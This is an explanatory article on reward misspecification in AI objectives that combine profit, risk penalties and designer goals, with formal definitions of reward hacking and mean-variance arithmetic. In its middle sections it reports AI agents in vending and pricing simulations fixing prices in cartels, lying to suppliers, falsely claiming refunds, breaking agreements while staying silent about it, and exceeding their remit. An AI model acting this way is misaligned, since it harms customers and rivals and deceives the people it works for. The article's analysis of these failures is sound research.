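# Reward misspecification in AI objectives that combine profit, risk penalties and designer-chosen goals

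## What a composite objective is and how it can be wrong

A composite objective is a formula that scores an AI system's behaviour as a weighted sum of several quantities. In business settings, these are typically the money the system makes, a penalty for risk, and the designers' other goals, such as good service or keeping within the rules of a market. Developers use these formulas to train AI systems, and they give looser, verbal versions to trained systems. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an AI system receives and what its designers, or the people they work for, want. A system with a misspecified objective can score very well while doing the wrong thing, even if its learning worked perfectly.

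### Policies, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in some situation, takes an action, and arrives in a new situation. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule can include chance. For example, an agent that runs a shop might respond to a full shelf by cutting the price with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaving it alone.

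A reward function assigns a number to each step. For the shop, the reward for a day could be that day's takings minus that day's costs. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes the usual discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a dollar ten steps away counts for about 35 cents.

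A policy's return also depends on luck. The same policy earns more in a good week than in a week when a supplier fails, so one run is not enough to judge it. Expected return, usually written J(π) for a policy π, is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Nobody can observe J(π) directly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that people estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns.

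J ranks policies, and training searches for higher-ranked ones. Control engineers do the same thing when they minimise a cost function, as do utility theorists when they maximise expected utility. Knox and colleagues stress that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

### The general form

Knox and colleagues split the design of an objective for a self-driving car into two jobs. The designer lists everything that matters about a drive (progress, collisions, fuel, the passengers' experience, the effect on pedestrians and so on) and then combines the list into a single number. The simplest way to combine is to add. For an agent that handles money, the sum looks like this:

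score = expected payoff − λ × risk + w₁ × goal₁ + w₂ × goal₂ + …

| Symbol | Meaning | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| expected payoff | Average money gained or lost within the period over which the agent is scored | The designer picks the period and what counts as a gain; the agent's policy and the market determine the amount |
| risk | A measure of how uncertain the payoff is or how bad it could get, such as its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) | The designer picks the measure |
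| λ (lambda) | The weight on risk: how much expected payoff the agent will give up to remove one unit of it | The designer, ideally on behalf of whoever bears the losses |
| goal₁, goal₂, … | Anything else the designer wants more of, turned into a number; for something unwanted, the sign flips | The designer |
| w₁, w₂, … | The weight on each added goal | The designer |

Payoff has no weight of its own because only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every term doubles every score but doesn't change how the policies rank. The agent chooses its actions but has no control over the formula that scores them.

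Published trading systems follow this pattern quite closely. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) score a stock-trading agent by its annualised return, minus a penalty for downside risk (measured only from losing periods), plus a term for beating a benchmark and a term for return per unit of market exposure. The designer sets a separate weight for each of the four terms.

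Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, trains a currency-trading agent on a reward with eleven weighted terms. Profit after costs has a weight of 1.00, and a bonus for holding a profitable position has a weight of 0.03. The other nine terms are penalties, with weights from 0.01 for volatility in the account to 2.00 for forced liquidation, when the agent's positions close automatically because its funds have fallen too low. Saidd fixed the weights before the main experiments and describes them as a baseline, without claiming they are optimal.

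The general formula scores a policy over a whole period, while a reward function scores single steps. Expected payoff is easy to convert between the two because total profit is the sum of each step's profit. Risk can't be converted this way, because the variance of a year's profit depends on the distribution of profits across possible years and can't be calculated from one day's result.

Economists often model caution with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows, so that each further dollar adds less. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, in general, no per-step reward can reproduce the standard functions of this type, at least when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or higher, as it nearly always is in practice. Designers therefore tend to put a substitute into the reward, such as Saidd's volatility penalty, which depends on short-run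 swings in the account's value.

### Training reward and written instruction

An objective can be used as the reward in training an AI system. The formula then scores a very large number of steps (a million in Saidd's main training runs), and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent towards whatever raised the score. Today's language models also learn from rewards, though these rarely resemble financial accounts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes where these rewards come from. Some developers train a separate model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Some have an AI judge compare the answers. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that a program must pass.

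In the version with human feedback, the training objective is also a composite of the predicted approval minus a weight β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model. The penalty doesn't involve money, but the structure is the same, and someone has to choose β.

An objective can also be given as an instruction to a trained model. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits from it" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. These amount to a payoff term and a crude risk term expressed in words, without a λ.

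Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated business similar to that shop. An agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in an earlier simulated run of the same kind of business, each model was simply told to maximise its bank balance after one year.

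An instruction like that does not specify how much of its balance the agent should give up to deal honestly, so the model either supplies a weight for honesty from its training or acts as if the weight were zero. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record mean balance of $11,182 in the simulation while fabricating supplier bids. As the article notes, a simulation does not prove the model would do this in a live business. The result is still a clear example of a score that measures only the balance and does not cover behaviour such as fabricating bids.

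Most commercial agents built on language models have both kinds of objective, since a reward shaped the model in training and an operator's instruction then directs it. When such an agent misbehaves, it can be hard to tell which objective was wrong.

### A shop with three policies

An invented example will serve for the arithmetic. An AI agent runs a shop and can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Mean weekly profit ($ thousand) | Variance of weekly profit | Service score |
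|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 16 | 3 |

Variance is hard to picture because its unit here is thousands of dollars squared, so it is easier to look at its square root, the standard deviation. Weekly profit typically differs from its mean by about $1,000 under the careful policy, $2,000 under the middle one and $4,000 under the aggressive one. The service score stays the same from week to week.

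The owner wants the highest profit she can get with service of at least 5 every week. The aggressive policy fails this condition. The careful and middle policies both meet it, and the middle policy earns more, so she ranks the middle policy first, the careful policy second and the aggressive policy last. Variance doesn't affect her ranking, so a designer who gives the agent a risk penalty adds a concern she never expressed.

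### True objective, proxy and reward hacking

The true objective is what the designers or their principals (the people the agent acts for) want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers commonly use proxies because real tasks involve many conflicting wishes and because proxies are easier to measure or optimise. For example, engineers may want a recommender system to leave its users better off, but that is hard to measure, so they count clicks or viewing time.

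Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. They also define a "proxy gap", the true score minus the proxy score for a given output, but behaviour depends on the ranking, not on the size of the gap. A proxy that overstated every outcome by 100 points would have a large gap everywhere but would lead to the same decisions as the true objective.

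Reward hacking is a more specific failure, in which the agent raises the proxy score in a way that lowers the true objective. Skalse and colleagues, who offer the first formal definition, start from pairs of reward functions. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ is an improvement by one function and a loss by the other.

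Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the household. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and bedroom is incomplete, but it never reverses the household's preference between two sets of clean rooms. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone does reverse one of these preferences, which is enough to make it hackable. It ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, while the household prefers the two rooms, 2 to 1.

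This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, no proxy meets the standard unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two functions assigns every policy the same value. With a finite list of policies, useful proxies that meet the standard always exist. The definition also counts reversals that no learning algorithm would ever reach, and they concede that it is conservative.

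*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The two definitions can give different answers for the shop. If the proxy is profit alone, the agent picks the aggressive policy, which the owner ranks last. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable because it reverses her preference between the middle and aggressive policies. Under the base-policy definition, the answer depends on the starting point. If the shop previously used the careful policy, the switch left her worse off, and the agent has hacked its reward, provided the correlation condition holds. If the shop was previously in an even worse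 state, with less profit and less service, the agent has not hacked its reward, though she still does not have the policy she wanted.

Misspecification can also cause losses that are hard to notice. If service has a very large weight, the agent settles on the careful policy. Nobody would call that hacking if the careful policy was already in place, but the owner forgoes an average of $2,000 a week.

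### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified proxies into three kinds, which they explain with a simulated motorway where an AI system controls some of the cars. (They built nine flawed proxies in all, in order to see what more and less capable agents would do with them.)

**Misweighting** means that the proxy contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. If the proxy gives acceleration too little weight, an agent optimizing it will pollute too much. In the shop, the same error would be giving the service term too little weight to influence the agent.

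A wrong weight does not always cause harm. If a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the cleaning robot's household, a proxy that gives 1 point for each never reverses the household's preference between two sets of clean rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the household prefers a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom (3 points against 2.5), but the proxy still gives the attic and bedroom the higher score (2 against 1).

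**Ontological error** means that the proxy uses a different measure of the same concept. For example, a traffic planner can define congestion as a long average commute or as a low average speed. These measures can give different results when a few cars wait on a slip road so that the many cars on the motorway don't have to slow down to let them in. Average speed is then high, but the people on the slip road are not getting to work. A shop that measured its service by counting refund requests would run a similar risk, since an agent can reduce refund requests by making them difficult to file.

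**Scope error** means that the proxy measures the right thing over only part of the domain. If monitoring every road costs too much, a city might monitor only its highways, and a system that optimises highway speeds can then push congestion onto local streets. The shop's service score would have this error if it covered only weekday customers.

These kinds of error overlap, most clearly when a term is missing. One of the nine proxies, for a simulated government response to COVID-19, covers health and the economy but leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues classify this as ontological error, but it could equally be called misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues list missing attributes separately in their checklist for reward designers, because a reward function gives no weight to outcomes it omits. The choice of label matters less than adding the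 missing term.

All three kinds presuppose that a sum with the right terms and weights would be correct, but the owner's wish may not fit any such sum. A weighted sum keeps rewarding service at the same rate as the score rises from 5 to 9, although she asked for nothing above 5. It also lets a large enough profit make up for a service score of 3, which she will not accept for any amount of profit.

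Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. If any per-step reward ranks all policies the way an objective with several goals does, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking. No per-step reward can therefore express an objective that doesn't reduce to a weighted sum. One of their examples is maximising one goal subject to another reaching a threshold, where the only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy already meets. The owner's objective has this form, except that her threshold applies to every single week and theirs applies to an expected total.

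Skalse and Abate's result concerns the ranking of all policies, but a designer may only care about which one comes first, which is a much weaker requirement. For any fixed policy that involves no chance, some reward function makes it the best one. The simplest such function rewards the agent for following that policy, which doesn't help a designer who does not yet know what that policy is. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger requirement because training seldom finds the best policy in complex environments, so the order among the others determines what the owner gets. For the shop, no choice of weights expresses the owner's wish in general, but a particular choice might still put the middle policy first among these three.

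## The profit term: what realised payoff counts and what it misses

The designer can measure profit from the figures in a bank account, without surveying customers or training a judge, but has to decide which transactions count, when to stop counting and what unsold goods are worth. An error in any of these choices carries over into the objective.

### From transactions to a number

Suppose that in one week at the shop, customers pay $16,000, the agent pays suppliers $8,000, and rent and wages cost $2,000. The bank balance rises by $6,000. Goods bought that week for $1,000 are still on the shelf at closing time, with price tags totalling $1,800.

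| Rule for unsold stock | Profit for the week |
|---|---|
| Worth nothing until sold | $6,000 |
| Worth its purchase price | $7,000 |
| Worth its listed price | $7,800 |

Only the first figure is strictly realised payoff, meaning money gained by the end of the period. An agent can exploit all three rules. If stock is valued at nothing, every order counts as a loss until the goods sell, so an agent near the end of its scoring period does best to let its stock run out. If stock is valued at its purchase price, the agent can spend cash on goods that nobody wants without lowering its score. If stock is valued at its listed price, the agent can increase its score by raising that price.

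Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has used two of these rules. In *Vending-Bench*, its founders Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. They scored each model on the sum of its cash, any cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. In the best-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storage. Its unsold stock grew, and it finished with no more cash than it had started with. Backlund and Petersson describe this as a degree of mismanagement.

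The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, counts only money in the bank. Its prompt tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year" and adds, "Unrealized potential profits do not count towards your balance." This removes the credit for hoarding stock, but it also gives the agent no credit for the condition in which it leaves the business.

The length of the scoring period matters just as much. A $50 refund might keep a customer who brings the shop $10 of profit in each of the next ten weeks. The refund counts as a $50 loss if the designer scores the agent week by week, but as a $50 gain if the designer scores it over a quarter. An agent that maximises its score would therefore refuse the refund under weekly scoring and pay it under quarterly scoring.

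### Costs outside the account

| Choice in the accounts | What it leaves out | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's transactions count | Costs borne by others | Night deliveries wake the neighbours |
| Counting stops when the period ends | Costs that arrive later | Customers with a grievance shop elsewhere next year |
| Only money already paid counts | Legal exposure | A buyer falls ill but has not yet sued |
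| Every dollar counts the same, whatever its source | Losses to customers and rivals | The agent keeps money that it owes as a refund |

Stray (2025), in *Risks of AI as Economic Agents*, lists environmental destruction, privacy violations and discrimination among the harms that a profit-maximising AI system would impose on other people. He calls profit "a misaligned objective". Whether that is right depends on whose wishes define the true objective. The owner eventually pays for a lawsuit, so a score that omits it misleads even an owner who wants only profit. Leaving out the neighbours' lost sleep is a misspecification only if the owner or the designers care about the neighbours, or if the law obliges them to. Otherwise the agent is doing what its principal wants, and the objection is to what the principal wants.

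### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Experiments with pricing software have measured how much an agent can gain at its customers' expense. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) builds on work by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), who let programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action will eventually earn and corrects the estimate after every round. With enough training, they kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had designed them to. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

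This was a doubtful threat to real markets because such programs need long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models avoid the training problem. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that a firm can use one without training it for a particular market and can direct it in ordinary language.

Fish and colleagues therefore put language models into almost the same simulated market. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate agent sets each firm's price. After each round the agent receives both prices and its own sales and profit. It isn't given the demand formula or told that its rival is a computer, and it can't send messages. Its instructions are to "maximize the user's profit in the long run", with no mention of cooperation or retaliation.

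A firm's profit in each round is its price minus its cost per unit, multiplied by the units it sells. The cost is 1. With prices p₁ and p₂, and with x = e^(4(2 − p)) for each firm, the first firm sells

100 × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1)

units. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Working through these formulas gives the following profits per round.

| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
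|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: each firm does its best in a single round, given the other's price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Monopoly: both charge what a single owner of the two firms would charge | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If both firms charge the monopoly price, firm A can gain about 7 by undercutting firm B for one round. If B then drops to the competitive price and both firms stay there, A loses about 11 in every later round. Keeping the price high is therefore more profitable for any discount factor above roughly 0.4. The firms can sustain the high price without an agreement if each expects the other to retaliate and cares enough about later rounds.

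Neither agent's score includes the buyers' losses, which are larger than the firms' gains. At the monopoly price, buyers pay 31% more than at the competitive price and buy 73 units a round instead of 94. Economists measure a buyer's benefit as the most the buyer would have paid minus the actual price. By that measure, buyers lose about 39 per round, while the two firms together gain about 23.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first repeated an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second included an invitation to try risky or aggressive options and a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. The first prompt produced considerably higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly level, and total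 profits close to the monopoly maximum. An owner could easily choose between two such prompts without suspecting that the choice affects what customers pay.

The agents' written plans give some evidence about why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mention a price war, but 221 of these are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. That is a small sample, and what a model writes may not be what drives its choices. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early rounds, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The price data are also consistent with retaliation, since agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and the response faded over several rounds.

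The result holds with random noise in the market, unequal demand for the two products, firms that use different algorithms, instructions to discount the future, and the much newer GPT-5.2. But the market is simulated and uses a fixed demand formula. In a real market, high profits might attract new sellers who have no reason to keep prices up.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stray cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2020), which found that margins rose by 28% where two neighbouring stations both adopted pricing algorithms but did not change where only one did. Retaliation would produce this pattern because it needs two participants, but stations choose whether to adopt an algorithm and may differ in other ways.

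Besides setting high prices, agents can avoid competing by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models did this when they acted for firms that sell several goods and decide how much of each to supply. For financial markets, Fish and colleagues cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), who found that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Other investors pay for these profits, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has voiced the same concern.

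In all of these cases the profit term works as designed, and the owner may be pleased with the result. If the owner wants only money, the objective is not misspecified unless a regulator intervenes.

### Language models that run a business

When a language model runs an entire shop, bad results are harder to interpret, because the model may lack skill or may be pursuing the wrong objective effectively. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on the company's seven real vending machines, similarly separates capabilities from misbehaviour. A rough way to distinguish them is to check whether the behaviour raised the score the agent was told to maximise.

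Most of the early failures did not. In the original simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But Backlund and Petersson report that in its shortest run, the model mistakenly believed its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 daily fee.

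Anthropic's office shop, Project Vend, had similar trouble. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop lost money at first, that staff talked the model into steep discounts, and that the model claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* later put two agents in charge of a kiosk at the newspaper, with $1,000 to spend. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business was ruined. Buying the fish suggests that the agents were not seriously pursuing profit.

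Agents' competence is still a problem in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of machines where every restock requires a paid visit, and four of the five language models do worse than a simple rule-based inventory method. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to run a real shop in San Francisco. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. The size of the reported loss depends on whether rent is counted. Observer puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so including it lowers Luna's results by $90,000 a year. The founders say they want to learn what agents can handle, so even an accurate profit figure would not measure what they want from the shop.

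In simulation, however, the stronger models have become good at making money. GPT-6 Astra led the *Vending-Bench 2* table in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515, well above Claude Opus 5's earlier record. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location and each gets its own score. Reports on the two versions describe much behaviour that passes the test above because it raises the balance.

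Customers lost money when models failed to pay refunds. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told one customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Opus 5 made no such false promises but ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to the Japanese-language site TechFeed. A missing refund alone does not reveal the cause. The much weaker model in Project Vend also promised refunds that it never processed, TechRadar notes, but this could plausibly have been confusion, since the model was mixing up its own identity at the time.

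Opus 4.6 deceived suppliers about its purchase history, and Claude Fable 5 told one supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* classes as a lie. Inventing a competing quote costs nothing and can lower the price of every later order.

The most elaborate conduct involved rivals. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later in simulated time, and sold chocolate at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock.

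Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It was also the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with 2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, which relayed TechCrunch's account of Andon Labs' counts. After abandoning its agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not mention this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. It also went into wholesale without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

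The wording of the objective probably contributed. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an instruction to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", which a model could reasonably read as permission. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved better with the same goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less cartel activity than in earlier models, no deception and lower profits. GPT-5.5 took part in cartels, but it refunded every customer with a faulty item, quoted real prices to suppliers and still made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7, which did neither.

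The simulation's published rules also leave out the shop's reputation. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson calculate sales from price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and the successor's description names the same sort of factors. As far as the published rules go, a customer who never gets a refund costs the agent nothing later. A real shop would lose money through at least some of this behaviour.

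A model might also behave differently if it recognised that the money was not real. Five days before Andon Labs published the results above, Anthropic's own tests had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson's answer is that nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people tell a video game from real life.

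### When law and prices repair the profit term

Designers have serious reasons to leave the profit term alone. Customers who can go elsewhere pay only for what they value, so profit already contains a lot of information about what they want. Money is also harder to fake than a satisfaction score. Taxes on pollution, court damages for injuries and fines for fraud can turn losses that others would have borne into losses to the firm, which economists call internalising a cost. If a carbon tax is already in the accounts, the designer doesn't need to know how much harm a ton of carbon does.

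The correction for a harm that may bring a fine is the probability of the fine multiplied by its amount. In the pricing example, each firm gains about 11 per round by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so an expected penalty above that amount would make the monopoly price less profitable than the competitive price. To make the two firms bear their customers' full loss, the expected penalty must be about 19.5 per firm per round. If regulators catch one cartel in ten, the fine must be ten times the expected penalty.

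Realised profit can work well as a measure of harms that are visible, quick and easy to trace. A customer with a faulty product knows who sold it, and can complain to the card company or leave a bad review within days. If that would cost the owner more than a refund, and the loss would arrive before scoring ends, an agent that maximises profit will pay the refund without any separate term for honesty.

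Price coordination is a much harder case, because the law may not forbid it. Stray quotes the consultancy Charles River Associates (2023) on the possibility that AI agents could collude without communicating, and so without breaking any price-fixing law. The US Justice Department's 2024 case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, rests on an allegation that competing landlords shared confidential data with the company. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment shared only prices that anyone could see. But officials are unlikely to accept ignorance as a defence. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

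Detection is another weak point. Stray predicts that agents that know the law will exploit its loopholes, and that those penalised for bad behaviour will learn to conceal it. If so, a heavier fine raises both the cost of misconduct and the value of hiding it. An owner who can avoid paying through bankruptcy also doesn't bear the full cost, however large the fine.

Even a well-enforced law penalises the owner without automatically changing the agent's score. If a court fines the shop two years after the offence, the owner pays, but the agent's scoring year has already closed with the profit included. For the agent's objective to reflect the fine, the designer has to estimate the expected fine and deduct it when the agent acts. Somebody then has to choose another number, which the argument for plain profit was meant to avoid.

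Even if the law has been adequate for human firms, it may not be adequate for agents that pursue the balance alone. Stray asks whether there has ever been a truly profit-maximising corporation. Managers and staff have consciences and reputations, and many would refuse to invent a supplier's quote even when nobody could catch them.

Perfect laws would not make profit match the shop owner's preferences either. They would make her pay for the harm her agent causes other people, but poor service is usually legal. If customers keep buying and nobody has grounds to sue, the aggressive policy's profit is accurately measured and lawful, but she still ranks that policy last.

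## The risk penalty: how it changes choices and how it can be gamed

A risk penalty can change an agent's choice even when the profit figure is accurate. In the shop, subtracting λ times the variance of weekly profit gives the careful policy a score of 4 − λ, the middle policy 6 − 4λ and the aggressive policy 10 − 16λ. The aggressive policy scores highest when λ is below 1/3, the middle policy when λ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the careful policy when λ is above 2/3. With λ = 0.5 the owner would get the middle policy, which is the one she wants, but only by luck, since she never objected to variance. The same λ can make the agent turn down free money, and it may give little protection against a strategy whose losses are large but rare.

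### Other measures of risk

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | The mean return above a safe rate such as that on Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation |
| Downside deviation | The square root of the average squared loss, with every gain counted as a loss of zero |
| 95% value at risk (VaR) | The smallest figure for which the chance of a larger loss is at most 5% |
| 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average loss in the worst 5% of cases |

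Trading rewards already use some of these. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, subtract a weighted downside deviation as their downside penalty. The percentage and period used in VaR vary from firm to firm. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, describe VaR as the financial industry's emerging standard, which firms use by choice or because regulators require it.

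The Sharpe ratio divides an investment's mean excess return by its standard deviation, rather than subtracting a risk penalty as a composite objective does. William Sharpe developed it in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers. Institutional Investor's *Risk gets riskier* reports that California's public pension fund, the largest in the United States, treats the ratio as the baseline measure of risk-adjusted return. Doubling an investment doubles both its mean excess return and its standard deviation, so the ratio does not indicate how much to invest.

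The Sharpe ratio still matters for an agent with a variance penalty. Suppose a strategy has mean excess return μ and standard deviation σ, and the agent can choose the size k of its position. Its score is kμ − λk²σ², which is highest at k = μ/(2λσ²). At that size the score is (μ/σ)²/(4λ), where μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio. An agent that can freely adjust its position therefore prefers the profitable strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio, and any trick that raises the ratio also raises the penalised score.

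### Where mean minus λ × variance comes from

The variance penalty goes back to Harry Markowitz, who asked in 1952 how an investor should divide money among securities. Spreading money can reduce risk without lowering the mean return. For example, if two independent investments have the same mean and variance, putting half the money in each keeps the mean and halves the variance.

Markowitz's investor wants the lowest variance available for a given mean. Write X for the payoff, E[X] for its mean and m for the lowest acceptable mean. The standard method for a problem with a constraint is to attach a price κ to the constraint and minimise

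Var(X) − κ(E[X] − m).

Since κm is the same for every choice, it can't affect which one is best. Dividing by κ and flipping the sign turns the problem into maximising

E[X] − λ Var(X), with λ = 1/κ.

An investor who demands a high m has to accept a lot of extra variance for a slightly higher mean, which corresponds to a high κ and a low λ.

However, replacing a cap on variance with a penalty can change an agent's behaviour. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a choice between a safe action, with mean and variance of 0, and a risky one, with mean and variance of 1. If the designer caps variance at 0.5, an agent that must pick one action for certain has to take the safe one. An agent that may choose at random can take the risky action with a probability of up to about 0.29, which gives it a mean of 0.29. If the designer instead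 subtracts λ times the variance, choosing at random is never better than always taking the better of the two actions, and the agent takes the risky one whenever λ is below 1.

Neither version explains why anyone should care about variance in the first place. One justification comes from expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose the utility of x dollars is −e^(−ax), which rises ever more slowly with x, and where a higher a means greater caution. If the payoff is normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², expected utility is

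−e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2) = −e^(−a(μ − aσ²/2)).

With exponential utility and normal payoffs, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising μ − (a/2)σ², so the penalty matches expected utility exactly when λ = a/2. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) identifies this combination as the usual justification for mean-variance analysis.

The formula may also work reasonably well outside that case. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022) cites Levy and Levy (2003), who found that when investors can diversify, mean-variance choices almost coincide with those of prospect theory, a psychological model of how people treat gains and losses. In some engineering tasks, low variance is also one of the designers' goals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on components,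 where the manufacturer wants the components to be alike.

### Refusing free money

A free ticket that pays $4 or nothing with equal chance has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, because each outcome is 2 away from the mean. With λ = 1, the ticket scores 2 − 4 = −2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent refuses the ticket even though it cannot lose money by taking it.

For a gain g that arrives with probability p, the mean is pg and the variance is p(1 − p)g². The score is

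pg − λp(1 − p)g² = pg[1 − λ(1 − p)g],

so the agent refuses the ticket if λ(1 − p)g > 1. A larger prize makes refusal more likely. With λ = 1 and an even chance, the agent accepts any prize below $2 and rejects any prize above it. (This assumes that the ticket is independent of the agent's other income. A ticket that tended to pay when other income was low could reduce the total variance.)

The same can happen in the shop at λ = 0.5, the value that leads the agent to the owner's preferred policy. Suppose the agent can enter a free draw with a 10% chance of winning a catering contract worth $3,000 in profit. In thousands of dollars, λ(1 − p)g is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35, which is greater than 1, so the agent does not enter.

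An agent with exponential utility would never refuse this ticket, because its utility always rises with money. With a = 2, which corresponds to λ = 1, the expected utility is about −0.5 for taking the $4 ticket and −1 for doing nothing. The penalty gives the wrong answer because the ticket's payoff is not normally distributed. A normal payoff with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 would lose money about 16% of the time, and a very cautious agent could sensibly decline it.

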